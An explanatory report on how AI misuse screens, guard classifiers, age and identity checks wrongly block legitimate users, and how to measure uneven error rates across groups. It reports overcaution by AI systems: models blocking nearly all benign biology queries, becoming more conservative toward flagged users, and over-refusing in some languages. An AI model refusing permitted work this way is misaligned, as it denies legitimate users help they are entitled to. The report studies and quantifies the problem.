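# Uneven False-Positive Burdens When AI Systems Screen Users for Misuse

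## How misuse screening comes to block legitimate users

Misuse screening is the automated checking of an online service's users and their requests to stop fraud, hacking, weapons work, abuse and other prohibited uses. Banks and social networks did it long before AI companies existed. Companies that sell access to AI models now do it at several points, because a model that helps an engineer secure a server can also help an intruder break into one. A screen is any automated check that can limit a person's access on suspicion of misuse. The defender is the AI developer, platform or public agency that runs the checks and is responsible for their errors. No screen is perfect, so every screen also blocks some users who have done nothing wrong, an error called a false positive or wrongful block.

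Wrongful blocks affect speakers of some languages and dialects, and people in some regions and demographic groups, more often than others. The burden on the person also varies, depending on how severe the block is, how long it lasts, whether there is an alternative, and how often it happens again.

### The layers a user meets

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their defences as layered. OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection. Anthropic describes work ranging from writing policies and shaping training to real-time enforcement. Users encounter the first layers before they have any contact with the model.

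The first check is on the user's IP address, the number that identifies their connection on the internet. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, to block some addresses. OpenAI's *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* lists two possible triggers: a VPN, which hides the user's original address behind another one, and an address in a "high-risk area". Blocked users see an error page instead of the service, and may get back in once Cloudflare no longer detects suspicious activity. An address is weak evidence about a person, and one customer's behaviour can block strangers who share the same address. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that a single address of the older IPv4 type may represent hundreds or even thousands of users, partly because internet providers put many customers behind a shared one.

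Some users then face an identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a prompt may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. The user photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, mobile driving licences or temporary paper IDs. A legitimate user can fail because of a blurred photo, an expired document or a technical fault, but gets several attempts before having to write to the company. Users have less recourse in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security professionals. OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also says that after a technical error in its verification process, it removed access from the affected accounts and invited their owners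 to reapply, without promising approval.

The burden of a mistaken age check depends on how the company responds to it. An adult mistaken for a minor loses some features on ChatGPT but the whole account on Claude. ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as conversation topics, times of use and the age of the account. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, if the estimate is under 18, the account stays active with extra content safeguards and some feature limits. An adult can undo the change with a selfie or an ID where OpenAI offers verification. Anthropic restricts Claude's consumer product to adults. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables an account on signs that the user is a minor and reinstates it once the user passes an age check.

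Once a user has access, guard models examine their requests. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of the main AI model. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers run on every request and check everything the model takes in, including stored memory, search results and files. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that content the user never typed can trigger them. The consequence depends on the topic. A request that looks like offensive hacking may fall back to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets no answer. After a fallback, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The same safeguard may then trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation.

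OpenAI's guard models can also slow users down. For some requests to GPT-5.6, a model family of mid-2026, OpenAI runs an additional safety check that delays the answer and may withhold it. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, the check can temporarily run on all its requests, whatever their subject. OpenAI says a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation. The effects may be broader with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop tasks, including work unrelated to security.

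The main model can also refuse a request itself, because its developer trained it to. OpenAI's instructions for Daybreak distinguish these model-level refusals from system-level blocks, in which software around the model stops or reroutes the request. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes training that makes the model more conservative towards users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, so one false positive can make another more likely for the same user.

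Users wrongly flagged by one layer of screening can also face errors in the process for restoring their access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early 2026, its classifiers sent suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that this could catch legitimate or even non-security work, and directs affected users to an identity-verification programme to regain access. Developers flagged by mistake then had to pass a document check that also makes errors.

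Account enforcement has the most serious consequences. OpenAI may send a warning, suspend an account temporarily or close it permanently. Users can ask for a review of any of these actions, but there is no guarantee that a closed account will be restored. Anthropic also warns and bans users, and it can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which locks out members whose own accounts are in good standing.

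### Scores, cut-offs and error rates

Many of these checks score each user or request by how much it resembles misuse and flag whatever scores above a chosen cut-off. Most legitimate requests score low and most misuse scores high, but the scores overlap because honest and dishonest people sometimes ask for the same thing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about that work looks much like a request about a poison.

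The cut-off is a vertical line through both curves, and the screen flags everything to its right. Four quantities describe the result:

- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users or requests that the screen flags: the part of the legitimate curve to the right of the line.
- Recall is the share of actual misuse that the screen catches: the part of the misuse curve to the right of the line.
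- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual misuse.
- The base rate is the share of users or requests in a group that are actual misuse, before any screening.

Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate. As long as the scores for misuse and legitimate use overlap, no cut-off catches all misuse and spares all legitimate users. To do better on both counts, the defender has to build a screen that separates the scores more clearly.

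Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including what it calls a safety margin of content that was very likely benign but was blocked out of caution. In August 2026, it retrained the classifier to distinguish benign from dangerous requests more finely, and moved the blocking boundary so that far more of the benign ones got through.

When a face check turns away a genuine customer, identity testers call the error a false negative, or a false non-match, because a positive result in their test is a match between the person and the document. In misuse screening, the same wrongful block is a false positive. "False rejection" avoids the ambiguity. "Raising the threshold" is also ambiguous. People often use it to mean making a screen stricter, which is correct in face matching, where a high score means resemblance. Where a high score means suspicion, a stricter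 screen has a lower threshold. It is safer to ask whether a change will flag more people or fewer.

### A worked example

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 users, 900,000 in group A and 100,000 in group B. In each group, 0.1% of users misuse the service. Its screen catches 90% of misusers in both groups, but it wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate users in A and 1.5% in B.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole service |
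|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misusers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Misusers caught | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Legitimate users | 899,100 | 99,900 | 999,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Wrongly blocked (approx.) | 4,495 | 1,499 | 5,994 |
| Precision | 15% | 6% | 13% |

The screen catches 900 of the 1,000 misusers and wrongly blocks about 5,994 people, so only about 13% of those it flags are misusers. An overall false-positive rate of 0.6% sounds small, but it applies to almost a million people, while the 90% recall applies to a thousand. In general:

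precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The share of blocked users who are misusers depends heavily on the base rate. If 1% of users were misusers and the screen's error rates stayed the same, about 60% of blocked users would be misusers. If only one user in 100,000 were a misuser, the screen would catch nine people and wrongly block about 6,000. A defender may still accept that ratio when the harm is grave enough, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fable 5's launch, saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

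Group B makes up 10% of users but 25% of those wrongly blocked. A legitimate member of B is three times as likely to be blocked as a legitimate member of A. A flag is also weaker evidence of misuse in B, where about 6% of flagged members are misusers, compared with 15% in A. A reviewer who trusts every flag equally will therefore be wrong more often about B. These differences don't show up in the service-wide figures, because the overall false-positive rate of 0.6% is close to that of A, the much larger group, and recall is the same in both groups.

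A modest difference in average score, caused for instance by a dialect that the classifier handles a little worse, can produce such a gap. If the scores of legitimate users follow bell curves of equal width, shifting B's curve about 0.4 standard deviations to the right of A's is enough to triple the false-positive rate at this cut-off. The effect is this large because blocking happens in the tail, where a small shift in the average greatly changes the share of users above the cut-off.

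The example assumes each user is judged once, but a guard model judges every request. If the same rates applied to each request and errors were independent, a legitimate user who sent 100 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful flag in group A and a 78% chance in group B. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a person whose work or way of writing triggers a classifier once will probably trigger it again. This concentrates the burden on fewer people and makes it heavier for each of them.

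### Three reasons for a gap

A defender who finds that one group meets more blocks than another has to ask why, since the remedy depends on the cause.

The screen may be less accurate for the group. In the example, misuse is no more common in B than in A, yet legitimate members of B get higher scores. Better data, a better classifier or a different kind of check could reduce this error.

Groups may differ in their base rates of misuse. If a screen has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% in two groups, and the misuse rate is 1% in one and 0.1% in the other, it flags about 1.4% of the first group and 0.6% of the second. The difference consists of misusers caught, and legitimate users in both groups are equally likely to be flagged. A screen that uses group membership as evidence is harder to judge. A network filter does this when it treats an address in a "high-risk area" as suspicious.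 If misuse really is more common there, the filter may catch more of it overall, but legitimate users in the area get higher scores because of what their neighbours do. Whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness and cannot be decided from accuracy figures. The defender's estimate of the base rate may also depend on whom earlier screens happened to catch.

A policy may also exclude a group on purpose. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* warns that accounts used outside the listed countries may be blocked or suspended, and Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Programmes that relax screening also have limits. OpenAI, for example, does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals access with fewer blocks, but it takes into account the legal environment in which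 an organisation works and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. People can object to these rules, but a more accurate classifier would not let in the honest researchers they exclude, because the rules are working as written.

Deliberate exclusions can also produce ordinary errors. OpenAI does not offer its services in some countries, and it acknowledges that people in supported countries sometimes get a message saying they are in an unsupported one, for example after a trip abroad.

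Policy also affects what a defender counts as an error. Anthropic defines a classifier's false positives as flags on content outside the scope it has chosen to guard, and for Fable 5 that scope includes much professional virology and drug design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and advises against using the model for professional biology research, yet it lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. These statements are compatible because a vaccine researcher who is switched to another model counts as a correct flag under Anthropic's definition, even though the same switch would be a wrongful block under a definition based on whether the user was legitimate. Two defenders' false-positive rates are comparable only if both define misuse the same way.

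## Measuring who is wrongly blocked

A defender who suspects a gap like the one between groups A and B has to find out which blocked users were legitimate and which group each belonged to. Most services don't have either piece of information. Measuring the gap takes seven steps, in a fixed order: defining a legitimate case, choosing the groups, finding or inferring who belongs to them, drawing a sample, labeling it, comparing the error rates, and stating how much of the difference could be due to chance.

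### Legitimate cases and groups

The defender should write down the definition of a wrongful block before looking at what the screen flagged, because the definition determines what counts as an error. It needs to specify whether errors are counted per user, per request or per post, since the same screen can have very different error rates per user and per request.

Language is the easiest way to group users, since software can usually recognise it from the text, but it may be too coarse. *HateDay* (2024), a set of 240,000 labelled tweets in eight languages, also covers four countries, because results for a whole language can hide differences between countries that share it. Few services record dialect or ethnicity, and even location data is incomplete. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Twitter, had a self-reported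 location for only about a quarter of users, so it reported results mainly by language and used countries as a secondary check.

A defender can infer group membership from names, places or ways of writing, but mistakes in the inference usually shrink the measured gap between groups. If 30% of the people the software places in group B really belong to A, the measured rate for B drops from 1.5% to 1.2%. The measured gap can also be too large if the software recognises only the people who use the most dialect and the screen wrongly blocks them most often.

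Establishing who was legitimate is even harder, because a block prevents the behaviour that would have shown what the person wanted. A chemist who never receives an answer cannot show what she would have done with it, and a closed account produces no further evidence. For minor misuse, the defender can let through a small random share of flagged requests and see what follows. That is hard to justify where one successful misuse could be catastrophic.

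Successful appeals confirm errors, but they are a poor substitute for measuring false-positive rates, because appeals come only from people who know they can appeal, can write in a language the company reads, and have the documents it wants. In the hypothetical service, suppose every appeal by a legitimate user succeeds, and 20% of those wrongly blocked in group A appeal but only 5% in group B. The defender would count 899 confirmed errors in A and 75 in B. That is 10 per 10,000 users in A and 7.5 in B, so group B would appear to be treated better even though its false-positive rate is three times as high.

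### What EU law allows

The defender could ask users for their ethnicity, but data-protection law restricts this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which cover race and ethnicity, health, sex life and sexual orientation, political, religious and philosophical views, union membership, genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person. Language, dialect, age, sex and country of residence are not on the list, although they are still personal data when linked to a person. However, a dialect label that the defender keeps to infer ethnicity may well count as data on ethnic origin.

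Van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that Article 10 of the EU AI Act of 2024 obliged providers to examine their datasets for bias and correct it. Article 10(5) made a narrow exception that let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data for that purpose. A misuse screen outside the high-risk list could not rely on this exception.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader rule. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new rule also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use a system. The preamble justifies this extension by noting that bias can arise outside high-risk systems and through the actions of those who use them.

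The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* permits such processing only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The defender limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
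- Only authorised people bound to confidentiality have access, and the defender documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The defender deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The defender's records explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Bias in a screen that locks people out of a public service would probably meet this condition more easily than bias in one that occasionally switches a user to a weaker model.

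These conditions affect the choice of test. Matched prompts and written test sets need no data about real users' ethnicity, so a defender has to explain why these methods would not be enough before it collects such data. The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out giving the raw data to an outside auditor. The deletion rule makes it harder to track the same gap over several years. The extension to other systems creates no duty to look for bias, so a company that chooses not to measure its group error rates does not breach Article 4a by that choice.

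According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the extension include a test of strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that civil-society groups opposed the wider collection of sensitive data, while legislators held that reducing bias is a public interest comparable to data protection. Hunton notes that the final text restored a stricter standard for using the data. Defenders outside the EU have to check their own national law.

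### Sampling and labelling

A defender who reviews only flagged cases learns the screen's precision. The false-positive rate also requires a count of the legitimate users who passed. If the service knows how many users each group has in total, it can calculate the rate without labelling them all:

false-positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − base rate)

In group B, the screen flags 1,589 of 100,000 users, or 1.59%. If reviewers find that 94.3% of a random sample of those flags were mistakes, multiplying the two percentages gives a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. The exact base rate of misuse barely affects this estimate as long as misuse is rare. This method does not measure recall, which would require reviewers to also label cases that the screen let through.

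Either way, the result depends on the reviewers. If they misread a dialect as the classifier does and uphold a third of the wrongful flags in group B, the measured rate falls from 1.5% to 1.0% and a threefold gap looks like a twofold one. Reviewers should therefore know the language or dialect and label cases without seeing the screen's decision. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet, but the labellers still agreed only moderately on whether posts were hateful or merely offensive. Where careful reviewers disagree, the defender should report the false-positive rate both with the doubtful cases counted as legitimate and with them counted as misuse.

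### Matched prompts

A matched test keeps a sentence fixed and changes one feature, such as its dialect or the group it mentions. If the verdict changes, that feature is the cause. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) applies this design to hate-speech classification. Its material comes from HateCheck, an English test suite of 3,728 short statements that its makers labelled hateful or non-hateful. Many of them come from templates with a slot for a group. In 421 templates, the wording is identical for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Another 132 templates exist only for some groups. Most of those contain reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, or harmless words that look like slurs.

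In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the statements to four language models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) and asked each for a verdict, a confidence score and a short reason. All four did very well by the usual standard, balanced accuracy, scoring between 0.953 and 0.966. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of hateful and non-hateful statements that a model classifies correctly.

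The researchers then calculated each group's excess error. For every template, they took the model's error on one group (1 if wrong, 0 if right), subtracted its average error on the other six groups, and averaged the differences over all templates. Since the wording and the correct answer stay the same, only the group's name can produce an excess. They estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling the templates 2,000 times.

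Before matching, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 shared templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the shared templates do not include. Wrongful flags on statements about gay people also clustered on reclaimed slurs and lookalike words. Wang and Song conclude that most false-positive gaps came from the make-up of the test suite, and that the models flag the way some groups talk among themselves more than they flag mentions of a group.

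That reading fits the list of errors, but without the reclaimed slurs, at most five errors about Black people remain. The interval includes both almost no effect of the group's name and an effect nearly as large as the raw gap.

Other wrongful flags were unrelated to the group. MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it, and these errors were spread evenly across groups. All four models got the same 26 statements wrong, but if their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about three. Of those 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets that are not protected groups, which HateCheck labels non-hateful. The models applied a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does, and a tester using that definition would not have counted these 24 flags as errors.

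For missed hate speech, by contrast, the gaps remained after matching. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. In 22 of 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, its stated reason was that the statement was personal or did not target a group, yet it classified the same words as an attack on a protected group when they named another group. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, with sex listed as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. The stated reasons may not be what produced the verdicts, but the gap is measured from the verdicts alone.

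Matching helps test whether the word "Black" makes a model more suspicious, because it excludes reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. A measure of who gets blocked should count those slurs, because people actually use them. GLM's 13 errors, at a rate of 10.4%, imply about 125 non-hateful statements about Black people, of which 96 were matched and about 29 were not. GLM made errors on at least eight of the 29 unmatched statements, more than a quarter. It made at most five errors on the matched statements, a rate of about 5% or less.

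The burden on real speakers depends on how often they use the expressions that GLM misclassifies. With the same two error rates, GLM would wrongly flag 5.4% of a person's posts if 1% of them contained such expressions, and 9.7% if 20% did. The share in HateCheck is about 23%, but that reflects its designers' choices, so neither the raw 10.4% nor the matched figure estimates the real burden. A defender should report both, because comparing them helps show which repair is needed. A gap that remains after matching suggests that the classifier reacts to the group's name, while one that disappears suggests that it misclassifies certain expressions.

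HateCheck also varies whom a statement is about, whereas a screen blocks the person who wrote it. To test whether a screen treats speakers differently, a tester would write the same request in two dialects, as researchers have done with AI assistants. This would still cover only the requests the tester thought of, and speakers of different dialects may also raise different subjects. Wang and Song also note that the sentences are artificial, the suite is in English, and Chinese companies made all four models.

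### Native-written test sets

A tester can ask speakers of a language to write the test cases themselves instead of altering one sentence. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026, Journal of Online Trust and Safety) reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard test sets), of which 27 test safety and ten test general language ability. Only eight of the 37 were written entirely by native speakers, largely because translating from English is cheaper.

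Translation can ruin a test for wrongful blocks. LinguaSafe, one of the benchmarks, initially had translation error rates of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay, then cut them to 12% and 3% using language models and human correction. If a screen flags a garbled translation of a harmless request, the tester learns little about how it treats Bengali speakers. Translators also tend to use the formal standard language. IndoSafety found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese or Sundanese.

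Collecting text written by native speakers is slow and expensive, and the writers may not be representative. AraSafe has 12,000 prompts written by 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries, but about two-thirds of the writers came from Egypt. AfriHate, which has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, required the work of more than 20 institutions.

Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measure false positives systematically, and seven ignore them. Eighteen make no allowance for dialect or for code-switching (mixing languages within a conversation or sentence). They name four benchmarks (AfriHate, AraSafe, BengaliMoralBench and SGToxicGuard) as models of native, participatory design, but all four score zero for measuring false positives. The test sets that best reflect how people speak were therefore not designed to measure how often a screen wrongly blocks people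 for speaking that way.

The errors can be very large when they are measured. One of the five benchmarks, CSRT, tested filters that block text a language model finds statistically unlikely, on the theory that attacks look unusual. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless code-switched ones. LinguaSafe, another of the five, found that Claude gave fewer unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was oversensitive more often, which a test of unsafe answers alone would have missed.

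Many benchmarks report F1, a single score that combines precision and recall. A low F1 can show that a model performs badly without showing whether it blocks harmless text or misses harmful text. On RabakBench, a test set from Singapore, the guard model WildGuard scored 78.89% in Singlish, the local creole, and 2.32% in Tamil. The Tamil score may mean that WildGuard missed nearly all harmful Tamil text, in which case it may rarely have blocked innocent Tamil speakers.

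The quality of the test set also affects the comparison. In one shared task on hate speech, the best system scored an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a language with few digital resources, and 0.81 in English. The organisers attributed the higher Bodo score partly to the dataset, in which the labellers agreed more often and the items were easier.

Mustafa and Wu draw six principles for multilingual benchmarks from their findings. A benchmark should contain a minimum amount of native-written data, report results for each language, and use harm categories that local communities helped define. It should also measure false positives as well as missed harm, treat dialect and code-switching as core conditions, and test systems in settings close to real deployment. For a defender studying wrongful blocks, the most useful test uses harmless native-written requests that resemble misuse and scores each language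 and dialect separately.

The evidence for the framework is moderate. One author scored all 37 benchmarks, and a second independently scored 12 of them. Their scores matched in 51% of cases and were within one point of each other, on a scale of 0 to 2, in 92%. They later clarified the definitions they had agreed on least, including the one for dialect. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that better benchmarks lead to better screens in practice.

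### Audits of live traffic

A written test set cannot show how often real users send each kind of message, so the defender has to sample actual traffic and have people label it again. Tonneau and colleagues collected all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, ten minutes after each appeared, so their sample still contained posts that Twitter later removed. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of the collected tweets against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. The team then ran publicly available classifiers and the language model GPT-5.1 on the same tweets.

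Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. No classifier achieved both high precision and high recall at any cut-off, and performance was particularly poor in non-European languages. A screen that flagged the top 3.2% of scores would catch about half of the hateful tweets, but only about one flagged tweet in 22 would be hateful. Most high-scoring false positives were profane or aggressive posts that attacked no protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech without expressing it.

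Ordinary test sets hide much of this. *HateDay* found that academic datasets substantially overstate classifier performance on real posts, especially in non-European languages. These datasets contain far fewer of the merely offensive posts that classifiers confuse with hate.

Poor performance in a language does not prove that its speakers are wrongly blocked more often. The share of hateful posts differs between languages and countries, and precision is lower where such posts are rarer, even at the same false-positive rate. To compare burdens, an auditor has to divide the number of wrongful flags in each language by the number of legitimate posts in that language.

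Outsiders face other obstacles. When Tonneau and colleagues checked the tweets again five months later, they could not assume that Twitter had removed the missing ones, because users delete posts too. Only account suspensions clearly showed that Twitter had acted. Conversations with an AI model are private, so only the company or an auditor it admits can label them. Although this design is the best for measuring the real burden, it is therefore the hardest for anyone else to check.

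### How many cases are enough

Wrongful blocks are rare in percentage terms, so a test needs many legitimate cases before a difference stands out from chance. The usual calculation allows a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist and asks for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, the number of legitimate cases per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

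For rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, the formula gives about 7.85 × 0.01975 ÷ 0.0001, or 1,550 cases per group. The tester would expect about eight wrongful flags in one group and 23 in the other. With so few errors, the formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed, and a more cautious version gives about 1,750. Detecting smaller gaps or meeting stricter standards requires far more cases.

| What the test must detect | Legitimate cases per group (approx.) |
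|---|---|
| 0.5% against 1.5% | 1,550 |
| The same, with a 90% chance of detection | 2,080 |
| The same, when making 20 such comparisons | 2,950 |
| 0.5% against 1.0% | 4,670 |
| 0.5% against 0.75% | 15,600 |

The third row is for a defender who checks many languages at once. At the usual significance threshold, one comparison in 20 will show a gap by chance even if none exists, so each comparison has to meet a stricter threshold.

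The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which requests from the same person are not. If each user contributes ten requests and the correlation between errors on them is 0.3, the tester needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many requests, or about 5,700 per group from about 570 users.

Small language groups often go unmeasured because samples this large are hard to collect for them. If a language makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 100,000 requests contains about 100 in that language, and reaching 1,550 would require labelling about 1.55 million requests. The defender can oversample that language, but it still has to find enough cases, and enough reviewers who both read the language and understand the kind of misuse. If the rate for a large majority group is already known precisely, the small group needs only about 700 to 800 cases.

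"Small" often describes the amount of data rather than the number of people. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, yet researchers commonly class it as a low-resource language because it has little digital text.

A small sample can also be falsely reassuring. If the true false-positive rate is 0.5%, a test with 200 legitimate cases has a 37% chance of finding no errors. If the rate is 1.5%, the chance is still about 5%. A defender who finds no errors in 200 cases can therefore report only that the rate is probably below 1.5%, which is three times the rate in group A.

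## Identity checks: documents, faces and age

Wrongful rejections are easier to measure in identity checks than in most other screens, because testers can recruit people who are who they claim to be. Every rejection is then an error, and the volunteers can state their own age, sex and ethnicity. The results show fairly clearly how often these checks reject genuine people, but less clearly which step is responsible.

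### The steps of a remote check

In a full remote check, the user photographs an identity document, and software tests whether it is authentic, compares its portrait with a selfie, confirms that the selfie shows a live person, and looks up the person's details in other records. Some services leave out a step, but a user who fails any step normally fails the whole check.

Document capture fails when the photo is blurred, cropped or badly lit, or when the card is too worn to read. A poor phone camera makes these failures more likely. Capture is particularly hard for blind users, who have to line up a card with a frame when they can see neither. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a paper on blind and low-vision people's access to government services, points out that document photos, selfies and liveness tests all assume a sighted user.

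The software tests authenticity by checking whether the document has the features expected of its type, whether it has expired, and whether it shows signs of tampering. A genuine document can fail because it is damaged, has expired, or has a design the software does not recognise. Holders of rare or newly redesigned documents are therefore at a disadvantage even with a perfect photo.

For the face match, the software finds the face in each picture, converts it into a list of numbers, and calculates how similar the two lists are. The user passes if the similarity score reaches a cut-off that the defender chooses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of this software. In *Face Recognition*, a NIST talk, Grother (2026) attributes the remaining errors of current algorithms to very poor images, long gaps between the two photos, children's faces,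 and injuries. The software works best within what he calls a capture envelope, a set of limits on blur, lighting, expression and anything covering the face. One version allows the head to turn or nod by only five degrees.

Skin tone affects false rejections mainly through the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that too little light can underexpose dark skin and too much can overexpose fair skin, and both raise false rejections. A fixed camera that isn't adjusted for height also raises false rejections for very tall and very short people, because it photographs them from an angle.

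The liveness test guards against someone holding up a photo or replaying a video of another person. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), the software either asks for an action, such as turning the head, or looks for signs of a live person in the image. Some people cannot hold a steady pose or align their face with the camera. The paper also warns that facial paralysis, atypical features and assistive devices may make age estimates from faces fail more often. How well the test works for blind users depends largely on whether the software gives spoken or other non-visual guidance. Governments are adopting stricter liveness and document tests in response to deepfake fraud, which makes good guidance more important.

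The record lookup compares what the user has entered with existing records. In its research, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the federal sign-on service Login.gov, compared details such as Social Security numbers, addresses and phone numbers with outside data sources. People can fail this check if they have recently moved or changed their name, or if their name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Retaking the photo does not help them, because the mismatch is in the records.

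### The GSA study

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, by Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, analysed a test that GSA ran from August 2023 to April 2024. The 3,991 people who completed it came from five ethnic groups: Asian American and Pacific Islander, American Indian, Black, Hispanic and white. They reported their own age, sex, ethnicity and skin tone, using the ten-shade Monk scale for skin tone.

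Each participant used their own phone, in their own surroundings, to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. GSA hid the vendors' branding where it could and did not tell participants whether they had passed. The researchers counted every rejection of a genuine person as an error, whether it came from image capture, the document test, the face match or the liveness test. They reviewed each transaction by hand to exclude fraudulent ones.

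The products have code names in the published results.

| Product | Average false-rejection rate | 95% error bounds | Groups outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (both rejected more often) |
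| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None named |

The paper prints Hedgehog's upper bound as 63.1%, but 53.1 plus 8.2, the stated margin, is 61.3.

Dingo therefore rejected more than 21.3% both of Black participants and of those with the four darkest skin tones. Wombat rejected fewer than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. Women, men and all three age groups (18–30, 31–50, and 51 and over) fell within the bounds for every product. Too few participants gave their gender as "other" for the researchers to analyse their results.

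Whether a product is judged even depends on the error bounds. For each product, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a sample, and recorded the largest change in any group's rejection rate in each one. They chose a margin that few of these largest changes exceeded and applied it on both sides of the product's average. With 13 groups to compare, this guards against calling a product unfair because one group's rate was high by chance.

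It also makes the margin wide. If Marmot rejected 6.5% of one group and 14.5% of another, it would still count as even. A group's rejection rate of 22% would be within the margin for Badger but outside it for Dingo. The study is good evidence that Dingo treated darker-skinned people worse than average, but much weaker evidence that Marmot and Badger treated everyone alike. Only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, and Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all had rejection rates close to their upper bounds for them.

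The US digital identity guidelines from NIST set a stricter limit on gaps between demographic groups. According to *Position* (2026), they allow no group an error rate more than 25% higher than the whole population's. The rule covers biometric error, but applied to Marmot's overall results it would put the limit at 13.1% instead of 15.0%.

The true rates could be higher than the study's, because people who gave up partway do not appear in the results and may have been less comfortable with the technology. However, participants who did not know they had failed could not try again, as real customers often can. If every attempt were independent, a second try would cut Marmot's rate from 10.5% to about 1% and Hedgehog's to 28%. But someone whose card the software does not recognise will probably fail every time, so retries help some people much more than others.

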